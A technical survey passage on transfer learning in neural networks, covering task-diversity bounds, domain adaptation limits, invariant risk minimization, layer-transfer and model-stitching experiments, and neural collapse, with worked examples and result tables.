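Requiring one B to suit every task amounts to assuming Content and Readout for an ideal extractor. The theorem shows that an extractor learned from enough source data comes close to the ideal one. Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for non-linear extractors, including neural networks, with a measure of the complexity of the extractor class in place of dk. Their version requires every task to have the same distribution of inputs. In their example, the inputs are ImageNet photographs and each task is to decide whether a photograph shows one particular class.

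### Source tasks must use every feature

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the condition on the source heads to non-linear heads and other losses, under the name task diversity. They compare a candidate extractor f′ with the true f by fitting the best possible heads to f′ and measuring how much the loss rises. Training can detect the average rise over the source tasks, whereas reuse depends on the rise for the worst target task. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every f′,

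worst rise on a target task ≤ (average rise on the source tasks)/ν + ε.

When this holds with a reasonably large ν and a small ε, an extractor that does well on the source tasks must also do well on the target task. The bound on the target error divides the source-data term by ν, so the guarantee weakens as ν approaches 0.

The coloured shapes show what happens without diversity. Suppose the true features are those of extractor A, (shape, colour), and each of 50 source tasks has a head that gives colour a weight of 0. Extractor B, which outputs (shape, 0), works equally well with all 50 heads, so the average rise in loss on the source tasks is 0 bits. On a target task of predicting the colour, the loss rises by 1 bit, from certainty to a 50:50 guess. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0/ν + ε, which holds only if ε is at least 1 bit, the loss of pure guessing, whatever the value of ν. More pictures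 or another thousand tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because A and B give the same loss on every such task.

The guarantee isn't much better when the source heads use a feature only slightly. For linear heads, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices w_t w_tᵀ, which measures how strongly the heads use the direction they use least. Two source heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an eigenvalue of 0.5. The heads (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) give about 0.0025, so the source-data part of the bound is 200 times larger, even though the second of these heads uses colour.

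Du and colleagues remark that their results also hold for an ordinary classifier with many classes, if the classes are diverse in the same way that the tasks had to be. Roeder and colleagues have a similar diversity condition, but ImageNet has too few classes to meet it for ResNet-50. Another theorem by Du and colleagues limits the size of the weights instead of requiring a small fixed k, but it assumes that the target predictor is a random mixture of the source predictors, so the target task still can't rely on anything that no source task used.

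A more powerful head cannot recover a direction that the frozen features leave out. *On the Limits of Latent Reuse in Diffusion Models* (Yu and Yu, 2026) proves this for models that generate data by removing noise step by step, often in a compressed latent space that developers freeze and reuse. In the paper's setting, the target data lie near a subspace with d₂ dimensions, and the frozen latent space covers another subspace. For any downstream model, the error includes an unavoidable term proportional to d₂ − Σcos²θ_j, where the θ_j are the angles between the two subspaces. If the target data vary along two directions, one inside the frozen space and one at 60° to it, this factor is 2 − 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It is zero only if the frozen space contains both directions. As an alternative, the paper analyses learning the latent space from source and target data together. Unlike a generator, a classifier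 can do without a direction that doesn't affect the label.

### Which unseen classes a trained classifier separates

These bounds describe the extractor that best fits the source data, but an engineer has the one that gradient descent produced from a particular set of classes. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses such an extractor after a single gradient step, for a network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and a squared-error loss. The analysis assumes that the number of examples, the input size and the number of features grow in proportion.

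In this limit the feature vector of an input x is the sum of two parts, plus a negligible remainder. One part depends only on the random starting weights. The other, the spike component, comes from training and depends on x only through the products β · x. There is one vector β for each pair of training classes, proportional to the difference between their average inputs. The products therefore measure where x lies along the lines that connect the training classes.

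Suppose two training classes have average inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that β points along (1, 0). Unseen classes centred on (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.4) have products with β of opposite sign, and the trained part separates them. Unseen classes centred on (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4) have the same product, so the network assigns both to the same training class, and only the random part separates their centres. For classes centred on (0, 1) and (0, −1), both products are zero, so training does not help separate them.

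Yoo and colleagues derived formulas for cohesion, which is high when features from the same unseen class are similar, and separability, which is high when features from two unseen classes differ. Cohesion grows with the size of β · μ, where μ is the average input of the unseen class. As that size grows, separability increases if β · μ has opposite signs for the two classes and decreases if it has the same sign. They found these trends by evaluating the formulas numerically and haven't proved them. The trends mostly persisted in simulations with more training steps or more layers, although separability sometimes fell in deeper networks when the similarity was very high.

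They then trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on photographs of cars (the CAR dataset), birds (CUB), products (SOP) or clothing (ISC), and tested them on classes that the training had left out. The score, Recall@1, is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. These are the results for ResNet-18 from random starting weights:

| Trained on | Unseen cars | Unseen birds | Unseen products | Unseen clothing |
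|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.0 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 19.8 |
| Birds | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Products | 17.5 | 9.8 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Clothing | 14.2 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

Training on the matching domain gave the best score in every column, and in 29 of 32 comparisons across all the networks and training sets. Two of the three exceptions involved birds. In one, a ResNet-50 starting from random weights scored 9.8% on unseen birds after training on products, but 6.6% after training on birds.

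A small set of related classes often helped more than a large, varied set. Adding 40 vehicle classes from ImageNet to the car training set raised ResNet-18's score on unseen cars from 27.0% to 44.9%, while adding all 1,000 ImageNet classes raised it only to 31.6%. But ResNet-50 gained about equally from both additions, and a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights gained from neither, scoring 89.5% without them, 89.1% with the vehicle classes and 76.0% with all 1,000 classes.

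To test the prediction about shared assignments, Yoo and colleagues removed unseen classes until no two had the same most frequent training class. Recall@1 was higher than after removing equally many classes at random in 53 of 64 comparisons. The average gain was a modest 2.3 percentage points, and the differences ranged from −6.0 to +12.7 points. Galanti and colleagues are more optimistic about new classes and argue that neural collapse helps transfer from few examples.

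### When the inputs change

The shared-extractor bounds assume that source and target inputs have the same distribution, or at least vary in the same directions. Stability matters when they don't. A well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2007) covers this case, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. For any classifier in a chosen set, with high probability,

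target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ* + a term that shrinks with more data.

The divergence is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs, over all pairs of classifiers in the set. λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the set achieves.

When the source data is labelled and the target data is not, the bound suggests training f so that its features have the same distribution in both domains. Domain-adversarial training, for example, trains a second network to predict which domain a feature vector came from, and trains f to make those predictions fail. This reduces the divergence, and training on the source labels reduces the source error. Neither controls λ*, which depends on f and can grow while the other two terms shrink.

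Zhao and colleagues show this with inputs that are single numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 if they are below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on every input in both domains, so λ* is 0. Suppose f adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is 0. But the source input −0.2 has label 1, the target input 1.8 has label 0, and both become 0.8. The same conflict occurs at every feature value, so at each value any head is right in exactly one domain. Its source and target errors therefore add up to 1, and a head that is perfect on the source data is wrong on every target input.

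In that example both domains have the same label frequencies. When the frequencies differ, matching the features causes errors of its own. Zhao and colleagues proved that

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)²,

provided that d_Y is at least d_Z. Here d_Y is the distance between the two domains' label distributions and d_Z the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Perfect matching makes d_Z zero, which makes the lower bound as large as it can be.

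Suppose that half of the source inputs have label 1, against 90% of the target inputs. If the two feature distributions are identical, the formula gives a combined error of at least 7%, but a direct count gives at least 40%. Any head predicts label 1 equally often in both domains in this case. A head that is perfect on the source data therefore predicts label 1 for half the target inputs and is wrong on at least 40% of them. For any other head, the source and target errors also add up to at least 40%.

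Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in domain-adversarial training on three datasets of digits whose label frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theorem but doesn't prove that the theorem explains it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the theorem that methods that match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

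### One head for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, impose a different requirement. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. It can succeed by recognising the landscape, and then fail on a cow at the beach. They assume that the training data are grouped and labelled by environment, which here means a set of conditions, such as a country, rather than Baxter's distribution over tasks. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in one country and 90% in another.

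An extractor f meets the requirement if one head g is the best possible head in every environment. For the usual losses, this means the average label for a given feature vector z is the same in every environment where z occurs. This is the Stability assumption stated formally.

They illustrate it with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a numerical label y. In each environment x₁ is random with variance σ², y is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. One environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. An extractor can keep x₁, x₂ or both, and the best linear head is then:

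| Extractor keeps | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only x₁ gives the same head in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data puts most of the weight on x₂, because x₂ predicts y more accurately in both. If x₂ later takes a value unrelated to y, such as a million, the predictions are far off. Matching feature distributions would also fail here, because x₁ has a different variance in each environment, so the method would discard the one reliable input.

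Finding such an f directly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. Since a change in the features can compensate for any change in the head, they fix the head to multiplication by 1 and let f produce the final score. The penalty for each environment is the squared slope of its error with respect to the multiplier, measured at 1. A slope of zero means that rescaling the score wouldn't reduce the error in that environment. In this version f is the whole classifier and the head only copies its output, which is one of the two trivial splits. The practical method therefore doesn't need a meaningful boundary between features and head, although the original condition was defined in terms of both.

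In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed a method that looks for features on which the same classification head is optimal in every training environment. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, such as the landscape in a photo, whose relation to the label varies. Even with unlimited data and a linear mixture, the method is guaranteed to find the best invariant classifier only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some classifier that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

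With too few training environments, an unreliable cue can look invariant. Suppose the environmental features have average y × m_e in environment e, where y is 1 or −1, with the same noise everywhere. A weighted sum of them with weights v looks invariant if v · m_e is equal in all the training environments. With E environments that is E − 1 equations, so a non-zero v always exists when there are at least E environmental features. For two such features with m₁ = (1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 1), the weights v = (1, 1) give 1 in both environments, so the sum of the two features looks reliable. In a new environment with m₃ = (−1, −1), the product is −2, and the sum points to the wrong class. Training environments therefore have to vary every cue worth discarding, much as task diversity requires source tasks to use every feature worth keeping.

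Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear mixtures, a classifier can nearly minimise the penalised objective and almost match the best invariant classifier on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one on environments far from the training ones. Its accuracy is close to zero where the environmental cues reverse. The theorem does not show that training would find such a classifier, but it does show that a low value of the objective is not evidence of invariance elsewhere. The same objections apply to several later variants of the method.

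### Which conditions an engineer can check

| Condition | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Source heads use every feature | The weights of the source heads |
| Source inputs vary wherever target inputs do | Unlabelled target inputs |
| Features have the same distribution in both domains | Unlabelled inputs from both domains |
| Label frequencies match | A sample of target labels |
| One head can serve both domains (small λ*) | Labelled target examples |
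| One head is best in every environment | Labelled examples from each environment |
| Environments outnumber the misleading cues | No direct check, since the number of cues is unknown |
| One f is exactly right for every task | No direct check |

The check on the heads takes little compute, but its result is easy to misread. An invertible change of basis can change the eigenvalues that measure diversity without changing any prediction, so the engineer should first transform the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance. Even then, the check covers only the features that the extractor kept during training. If extractor B output only the shape, as a single number, its head would use every available feature and pass the check, even though the extractor had discarded the colour.

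Similarity to the training classes is also an imperfect guide to whether features carry over. Yoo and colleagues estimated it by comparing the average feature vector of each unseen class with those of the training classes. For the ResNet-50 trained on birds from random weights, the median similarity of unseen birds to their closest training class was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, yet the network's Recall@1 on those birds was 6.6%. The median similarity for unseen cars was 0.85 on the same network, so its features probably all pointed in similar directions.

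The terms that fail in the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues can't be estimated from unlabelled data, so even a small labelled target sample is useful. An engineer with 200 labelled target examples can fit the head on 100 and test it on the other 100. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of that test is 4 percentage points, small enough to tell a usable extractor from a useless one. The result holds for data like the sample, so after a further shift the engineer needs new labels, which can also be used to refit the head, as in last-layer retraining.

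## Experiments that cut networks apart and recombine them

Researchers can also test the split directly by cutting a trained network at some layer, replacing one part and measuring the change in accuracy. If the two parts are separable, the change should be small.

### Copying the first layers to a new task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested layer by layer how general a network's features are. They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new upper layers with random weights, and trained those upper layers on B. If this network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the first n layers are general, at least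 with respect to B. They repeated the procedure for every n from 1 to 7, and also with A and B swapped.

They also ran a control in which the copied layers came from the network trained on B. They then trained new upper layers on B, so the source and target tasks were the same.

A network trained on B in the usual way classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly. The other networks compared with it as follows:

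| Layers copied and frozen | Control (B to B) | Transfer (A to B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Larger loss, mostly of the kind seen in the control |
| 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Loss mostly from features specialised for A |

The control lost accuracy in the middle of the network, even though its frozen layers had supported 62.5% accuracy with their original upper layers. The features therefore contained the necessary information, and upper layers that could use it existed, but gradient descent did not find equally good ones when it trained the upper layers alone. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers adjust to each other during joint training in a way that one side can't relearn by itself. The loss disappeared when they let the copied layers train as well.

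Without the control, a broken Independence assumption would look like a failure of Content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying four layers from A costs 6 percentage points and the control costs 5. An engineer who saw only the 6 would conclude that A's features lack something B needs, and might look for a better source task. The control suggests that about 5 of the 6 points come from the cut itself, so a better source task would hardly help, while fine-tuning or moving the cut might. (The subtraction is only approximate, since the two effects need not add up exactly.)

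When the cut is at layer 7, only the softmax layer is new. Training it is a convex problem, as with a linear probe, which is consistent with the control's recovery at this cut. The usual cut before the last layer therefore avoided co-adaptation in this network, but the features there were the most specialised.

Specialisation mattered more when the tasks were less alike. Yosinski and colleagues also divided ImageNet into 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones, assigning ambiguous cases by hand (pizza to man-made, strawberries to natural). With the most layers copied, transfer between these halves lowered accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. The random halves, A and B, were alike partly because ImageNet contains groups of similar classes, such as 13 kinds of cat, and each half received about six or seven of these.

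Even features from the distant task worked better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly as the first two layers were given random weights, and was close to chance with three or more random layers. In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues had found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones on Caltech-101, a much smaller dataset. Yosinski and colleagues warned that their network with three random layers never converged and that other settings might have worked better.

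The most surprising result came from fine-tuning the copied layers. Networks that started from A's layers and then trained every layer on B were more accurate than networks trained only on B, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. The extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because the fine-tuned control trained for just as long and the transferred networks still beat it by 1.4%. Starting from another task's features helped even with 645,000 target images. Each training run took 9.5 days on a graphics processor, so there were few repetitions, and all of them used one early architecture.

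Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, varied both the position of the cut and the amount of target data. They began with everything frozen except the output layer, then randomly reinitialised more and more of the upper layers and trained them on the target task. In one test, they transferred a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to classifying breast cancer images. Freezing the best number of layers and training the rest on 5,000 images per class worked about as well as the usual method of training only the head on ten times as many images.

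The best cut moved towards the input as the target data grew, because the network could then learn more of its own features without overfitting. It moved towards the output as the source and target became more alike. When the source consisted of artificial images that shared only the simplest statistics of the target photographs, training the whole network from scratch worked best. The best cut for a trained network can therefore depend on both the target task and the amount of target data.

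### Reusing features or relearning them

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), an influential method, uses two loops. The inner loop adapts the current starting weights to one small task with a few gradient steps. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that this adaptation works better across tasks.

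A MAML network might learn a new task quickly because its starting weights are easy to adjust to produce good features for that task, or because they already produce good features and only the head has to change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested these two explanations in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) on MiniImageNet, where each task is to tell apart five unfamiliar classes from one or five labelled images of each. They trained a network of four convolutional layers and a head with ordinary MAML, then froze the convolutional layers and let only the head adapt to each test task.

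They also tried two simpler methods. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") updates only the head in the inner loop, both in training and at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") takes a network trained with ANIL and discards its head at test time. It then compares the features of a test image with those of the labelled images by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and gives more weight to the labels of similar images.

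| What adapts to the test task | Accuracy, 1 image per class | Accuracy, 5 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing, and no head (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Freezing the convolutional layers lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so the network mostly reused its features. Raghu and colleagues confirmed this by using canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer's activations before and after adaptation. The similarity was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the head.

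The network needed its head during training but not at test time. When Raghu and colleagues trained it without a head, using cosine similarity throughout, it reached only 38.3% with one image per class. A network trained by ordinary classification on all the training classes scored 39.7%, and one trained on all the tasks at once, without a task-specific head, scored 26.5%, below the 32.9% of random features. They tested all of these networks by the NIL method, so the differences came from the features. The features were therefore independent of the head only in the sense that it could be removed or refitted after training, because their quality depended on the head used during training.

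The test tasks came from the same collection of photographs as the training tasks, which favours reuse. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed the design of ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop and adapting only the extractor, so the features had to change for each task. With one image per class, BOIL scored 49.6% on MiniImageNet against 47.8% for ANIL, and 56.8% against 46.8% on photographs of cars. It did slightly worse than ANIL on one dataset, tieredImageNet (48.6% against 49.4%). When trained on cars and tested on birds, it scored 34.8% against ANIL's 28.3%.

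Oh and colleagues acknowledged that their training settings suited their own method better, but reported that it still performed better when each method used its best settings. The two studies are compatible. MAML reuses its features on standard benchmarks, but a network trained to change its features can do better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image.

All of these networks were convolutional. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) tested a transformer as the extractor in controllers that learn when to charge and discharge energy storage. The transformer improved final performance but slowed early adaptation, probably because the meta-learned starting point has less influence on a larger network. Adaptation speed doesn't show how much the features changed, so this result doesn't settle whether Raghu and colleagues' finding holds for transformers.

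### Joining two trained networks

The experiments so far train new upper layers. Stitching keeps the upper layers of a second trained network and trains only a small connecting layer. If f_B is the lower part of network B and g_A is the upper part of network A, the stitched network is

h(x) = g_A(s(f_B(x))),

where s is the stitching layer, usually linear. Both f_B and g_A stay frozen. The stitching penalty is the error of this network minus the error of A, so a penalty near zero means that A's upper layers can use B's features as well as their own.

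Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. Their receiving network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, with an error of 43%. They replaced its first layers with those of another ImageNet network, a network trained on photographs of places, or a network trained on both collections, and trained the stitching layer on ImageNet images. The errors on ImageNet were:

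| Layers replaced | From ImageNet network | From places network | From network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Joining the parts without a stitching layer gave an error above 99%, because separately trained networks store their features in different orders and at different scales. With a stitching layer, the first two convolutional layers were nearly interchangeable, whichever network they came from. The fifth layer of the places network was much less interchangeable, which agrees with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that later features are more specialised.

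Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, extended the test to newer networks, including a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights on CIFAR-10, then stitched each pair together at many different layers. Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. To check that the stitching layer wasn't doing the classification itself, they also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. This raised the error much more, especially at later layers.

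Networks trained by quite different methods were also compatible. When Bansal and colleagues joined ResNet-50 networks that had learned ImageNet features without labels to a network trained with labels, accuracy fell by up to about 5 points. Training on coarse labels (animals against objects) or partly random labels still gave early layers as good as those of a standard network, but the later layers were worse. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network whose later layers had been trained on only 10,000.

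Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014 that co-adaptation kept middle layers from being cut without loss, yet Bansal and colleagues could swap middle layers in 2021. The two experiments tested different things. Yosinski and colleagues discarded the upper layers and had to train new ones, whereas Bansal and colleagues kept upper layers that were already good and only had to learn a translation between two sets of features. Such a translation can exist even when gradient descent can't easily rebuild the upper layers. The architectures also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, low stitching penalties don't guarantee that retraining above the same cut will work.

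When the cut is just before the head, g_A is a single linear layer with weights W, and the stitched network computes WSz + b, where S is the matrix of the stitching layer. If the rows of W are linearly independent, some S makes WS equal to any new set of head weights, so stitching here is only a linear probe on B's features and the result hardly depends on A. Stitching at earlier layers is more informative because the signal has to pass through A's frozen non-linear layers. Bansal and colleagues cite this as an advantage over linear probes, which give early layers low scores however good those layers are.

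### Parts that fit without a trained connection

The stitching layer could be unnecessary if all networks represented their features in a common form. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing a set of training examples as anchors and replacing each feature vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' feature vectors. A head trained on these lists from one extractor can then take lists from another without further training.

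Suppose an input has the features (3, 4) and the anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. Another network might produce the same features rotated by 90 degrees, so that the input becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are unchanged. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the features never changes them, but other linear maps can. If the second network adds the second feature to the first, as in the earlier example of a changed basis, the cosines become about 0.87 and 0.96. Linear identifiability guarantees only that some invertible linear map relates the two networks' features, so this method needs a stronger condition.

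In practice the angles are similar enough for a head to work partly on another network's features. Moschella and colleagues trained heads on the features of one pretrained text transformer and attached them to others. On a task of sorting questions by type, the raw features scored 91.7 with their own head (on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100) and 21.5 with another network's. Relative features scored 88.1 and 75.9. A head trained on one vision transformer and attached to a smaller one scored 84.3 on 20 broad categories, against 91.9 with its own extractor. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes the scores were 48.3 and 78.9, so the exchange lowered the score much more when the head had to make fine distinctions.

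Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, a similar dataset with nine of the same classes. They cut both networks after the second of three stages, attached each extractor to the other network's upper part, and measured accuracy on the common classes without any fine-tuning. Three changes to training made the parts more compatible: starting both networks from the same random weights, adding a shared head that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and adding a shared head that classifies the common classes.

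| Training | Accuracy after exchanging parts |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Same starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared head for common classes | 65.8% |
| All three | 76.7% |
| No exchange (upper limit) | 85.6% |

Compatibility didn't reduce accuracy, since networks trained with all three methods scored 86.3% on their own tasks. When both networks trained on CIFAR-10, several combinations of methods reached the upper limit, so much of the remaining gap probably came from differences between the two datasets. The figures depend on normalising each test batch by its own statistics, because the averages stored during training were unreliable for recombined parts.

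Compatibility was harder to achieve when the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones. The shared rotation head then gave 19.7% instead of 50.1%. The features didn't need to be the same for the parts to be compatible. The rotation head produced more strongly correlated features than the head for common classes, but the parts worked less well together. Gygli and colleagues also used the method to update a classifier on several devices. They taught a shared head five new classes using one extractor and attached it to two others, which reached 91.7% and 91.6%, against 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained in full. Engineers can therefore make the parts interchangeable, but they have to train for it, because splitting a network isn't enough.

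### Stitching networks that use different information

Low stitching penalties don't imply that networks learn similar features, although Bansal and colleagues took them as evidence of this. Suppose again that every triangle is red and every circle is blue. Network B's extractor outputs only the colour, c = 1 for red and −1 for blue, while network A's head reads the shape from the first of two numbers. The stitching layer s(c) = (c, 0) puts the colour where the head reads the shape, so every picture gets the right label. The penalty is zero, although one network uses colour and the other uses shape. On pictures in which shape and colour are independent, the stitched network scores 50%.

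Smith, Mannering and Marcu (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, 2025) found the same effect in trained networks. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour per digit. At every layer they tried, they could join a network that had learned to classify by colour to one that had learned to classify by shape, and the combined network was more accurate on the same data than the shape network alone.

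Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into one trained on greyscale digits, using only colour patches to train and test the stitching layer. Accuracy was 100% at every layer. They then replaced the first network with random vectors, generated in one cluster per class. These could be stitched into the digit network, and also into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has an accuracy of 76.1% on real photographs. The ResNet-50's accuracy on the noise was below 5% when it was fed in before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third, and 100% at any later point.

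Smith and colleagues think that stitching worked because the features were well clustered. At the last cut, if each class occupies one point and no point is a weighted average of the others (with weights that may be negative), a linear layer with a constant term can send each point anywhere, whatever the points represent. It can send each one to a point that the receiving head assigns to the correct class, or to the wrong class. Smith and colleagues cut a digit network, stitched it back together and trained the stitching layer so that the network labeled each digit as the next one, which worked especially well at later layers. Accuracy fell when they spread out the clusters of noise. Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network generally doesn't produce well-separated clusters.

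Stitching accuracy is also a poor way to rank features. At some layers, the colour network's features improved on the shape network's own, but the shape network's features also improved on the colour network's own at some layers, so each seemed better than the other. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues couldn't stitch a network trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network, although the reverse worked at several layers. They suspected that the first network was less accurate on its own task. A stitch can also fail because training didn't find a linear map that exists.

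*Model Stitching* (2023) had already reported that features from late layers could be stitched into much earlier layers with high accuracy, even though late layers are thought to discard detail that early layers keep. Either the late layers keep more detail than people assume, or the stitched features don't match those that the receiving layers normally get. The noise experiments show that the second explanation is possible.

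Researchers have proposed stricter tests. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training the stitching layer on the task's labels with training it to reproduce the receiving network's features. Matching features would prevent the renamed-digits trick, because the layer would have to map a 7 to the receiver's features for a 7. It would not help with the red triangles and blue circles, where colour perfectly predicts all of the receiver's features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the false matches to ignored invariances, which are input changes that don't affect a network's features, and proposes testing compatibility backwards as well as forwards.

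A simpler safeguard is to test the recombined network on pictures in which the cues disagree, such as blue triangles. Without such pictures, an engineer can still use a transplant to test whether two parts work together on one kind of data. For that purpose, it doesn't matter which cue the extractor uses as long as the data stay the same.

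## What the features look like at the last layer

Smith and colleagues suspected that they could stitch unrelated networks together because the features of each class formed a tight cluster. Other researchers have measured these clusters at the penultimate layer and found that, in many networks, the training images of one class end up at almost the same point. This makes the source task easy, but it can leave little information that is useful for other tasks.

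### Four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They trained for 300 or 350 passes over the data, continuing after a network classified nearly every training image correctly. From then on the training error could hardly fall, but the training loss still did. During this phase they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

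1. The features of each training image move towards the mean of its class.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The head's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
4. The head comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to z.

The number of classes, K, determines the angle between the centred class means. In units where each centred mean has length 1, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, where c is the cosine between any two of them. The sum is zero because the means are centred, so c = −1/(K − 1). For four classes the cosine is −1/3, and the means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles.

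Suppose the source task has four classes, one for each combination of shape and colour. Extractor A, which outputs (shape, colour), puts them at the corners of a square, where the cosine between two classes is either 0 or −1. An extractor that also outputs shape × colour puts red triangles at (1, 1, 1), blue triangles at (1, −1, −1), red circles at (−1, 1, −1) and blue circles at (−1, −1, 1). Every pair of classes has a cosine of −1/3, as neural collapse requires.

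Papyan and colleagues tracked the first property by computing Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common centre, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised way of dividing by a matrix. With a single feature, this is the variance within classes divided by K times the variance between class means. If two classes have means of 1 and −1 and each has a variance of 0.25, the score is 0.25/(2 × 1) = 0.125. Halving the standard deviation of both classes lowers the score to about 0.031. In the trained networks, the score kept falling long after the training error had levelled off.

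Papyan and colleagues also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two, if the head is the best one for the features under a squared-error loss or the one that gradient descent approaches under cross-entropy. The head's weights for class c are then a multiple of the centred mean m_c. With z measured from the common centre too, the squared distance from z to m_c is

|z|² − 2 m_c · z + |m_c|².

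The first term is the same for every class, and because the means have equal lengths, so is the last. The class with the largest m_c · z therefore has both the highest score and the nearest mean.

In a collapsed network, the class means thus determine the head. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, used this to avoid training a head. They trained networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes other features apart, and then used the class means as the head's weights. This gave 75.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained linear head. It also matched the trained head on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it scored 86.8%, compared with 84.8% for the trained head.

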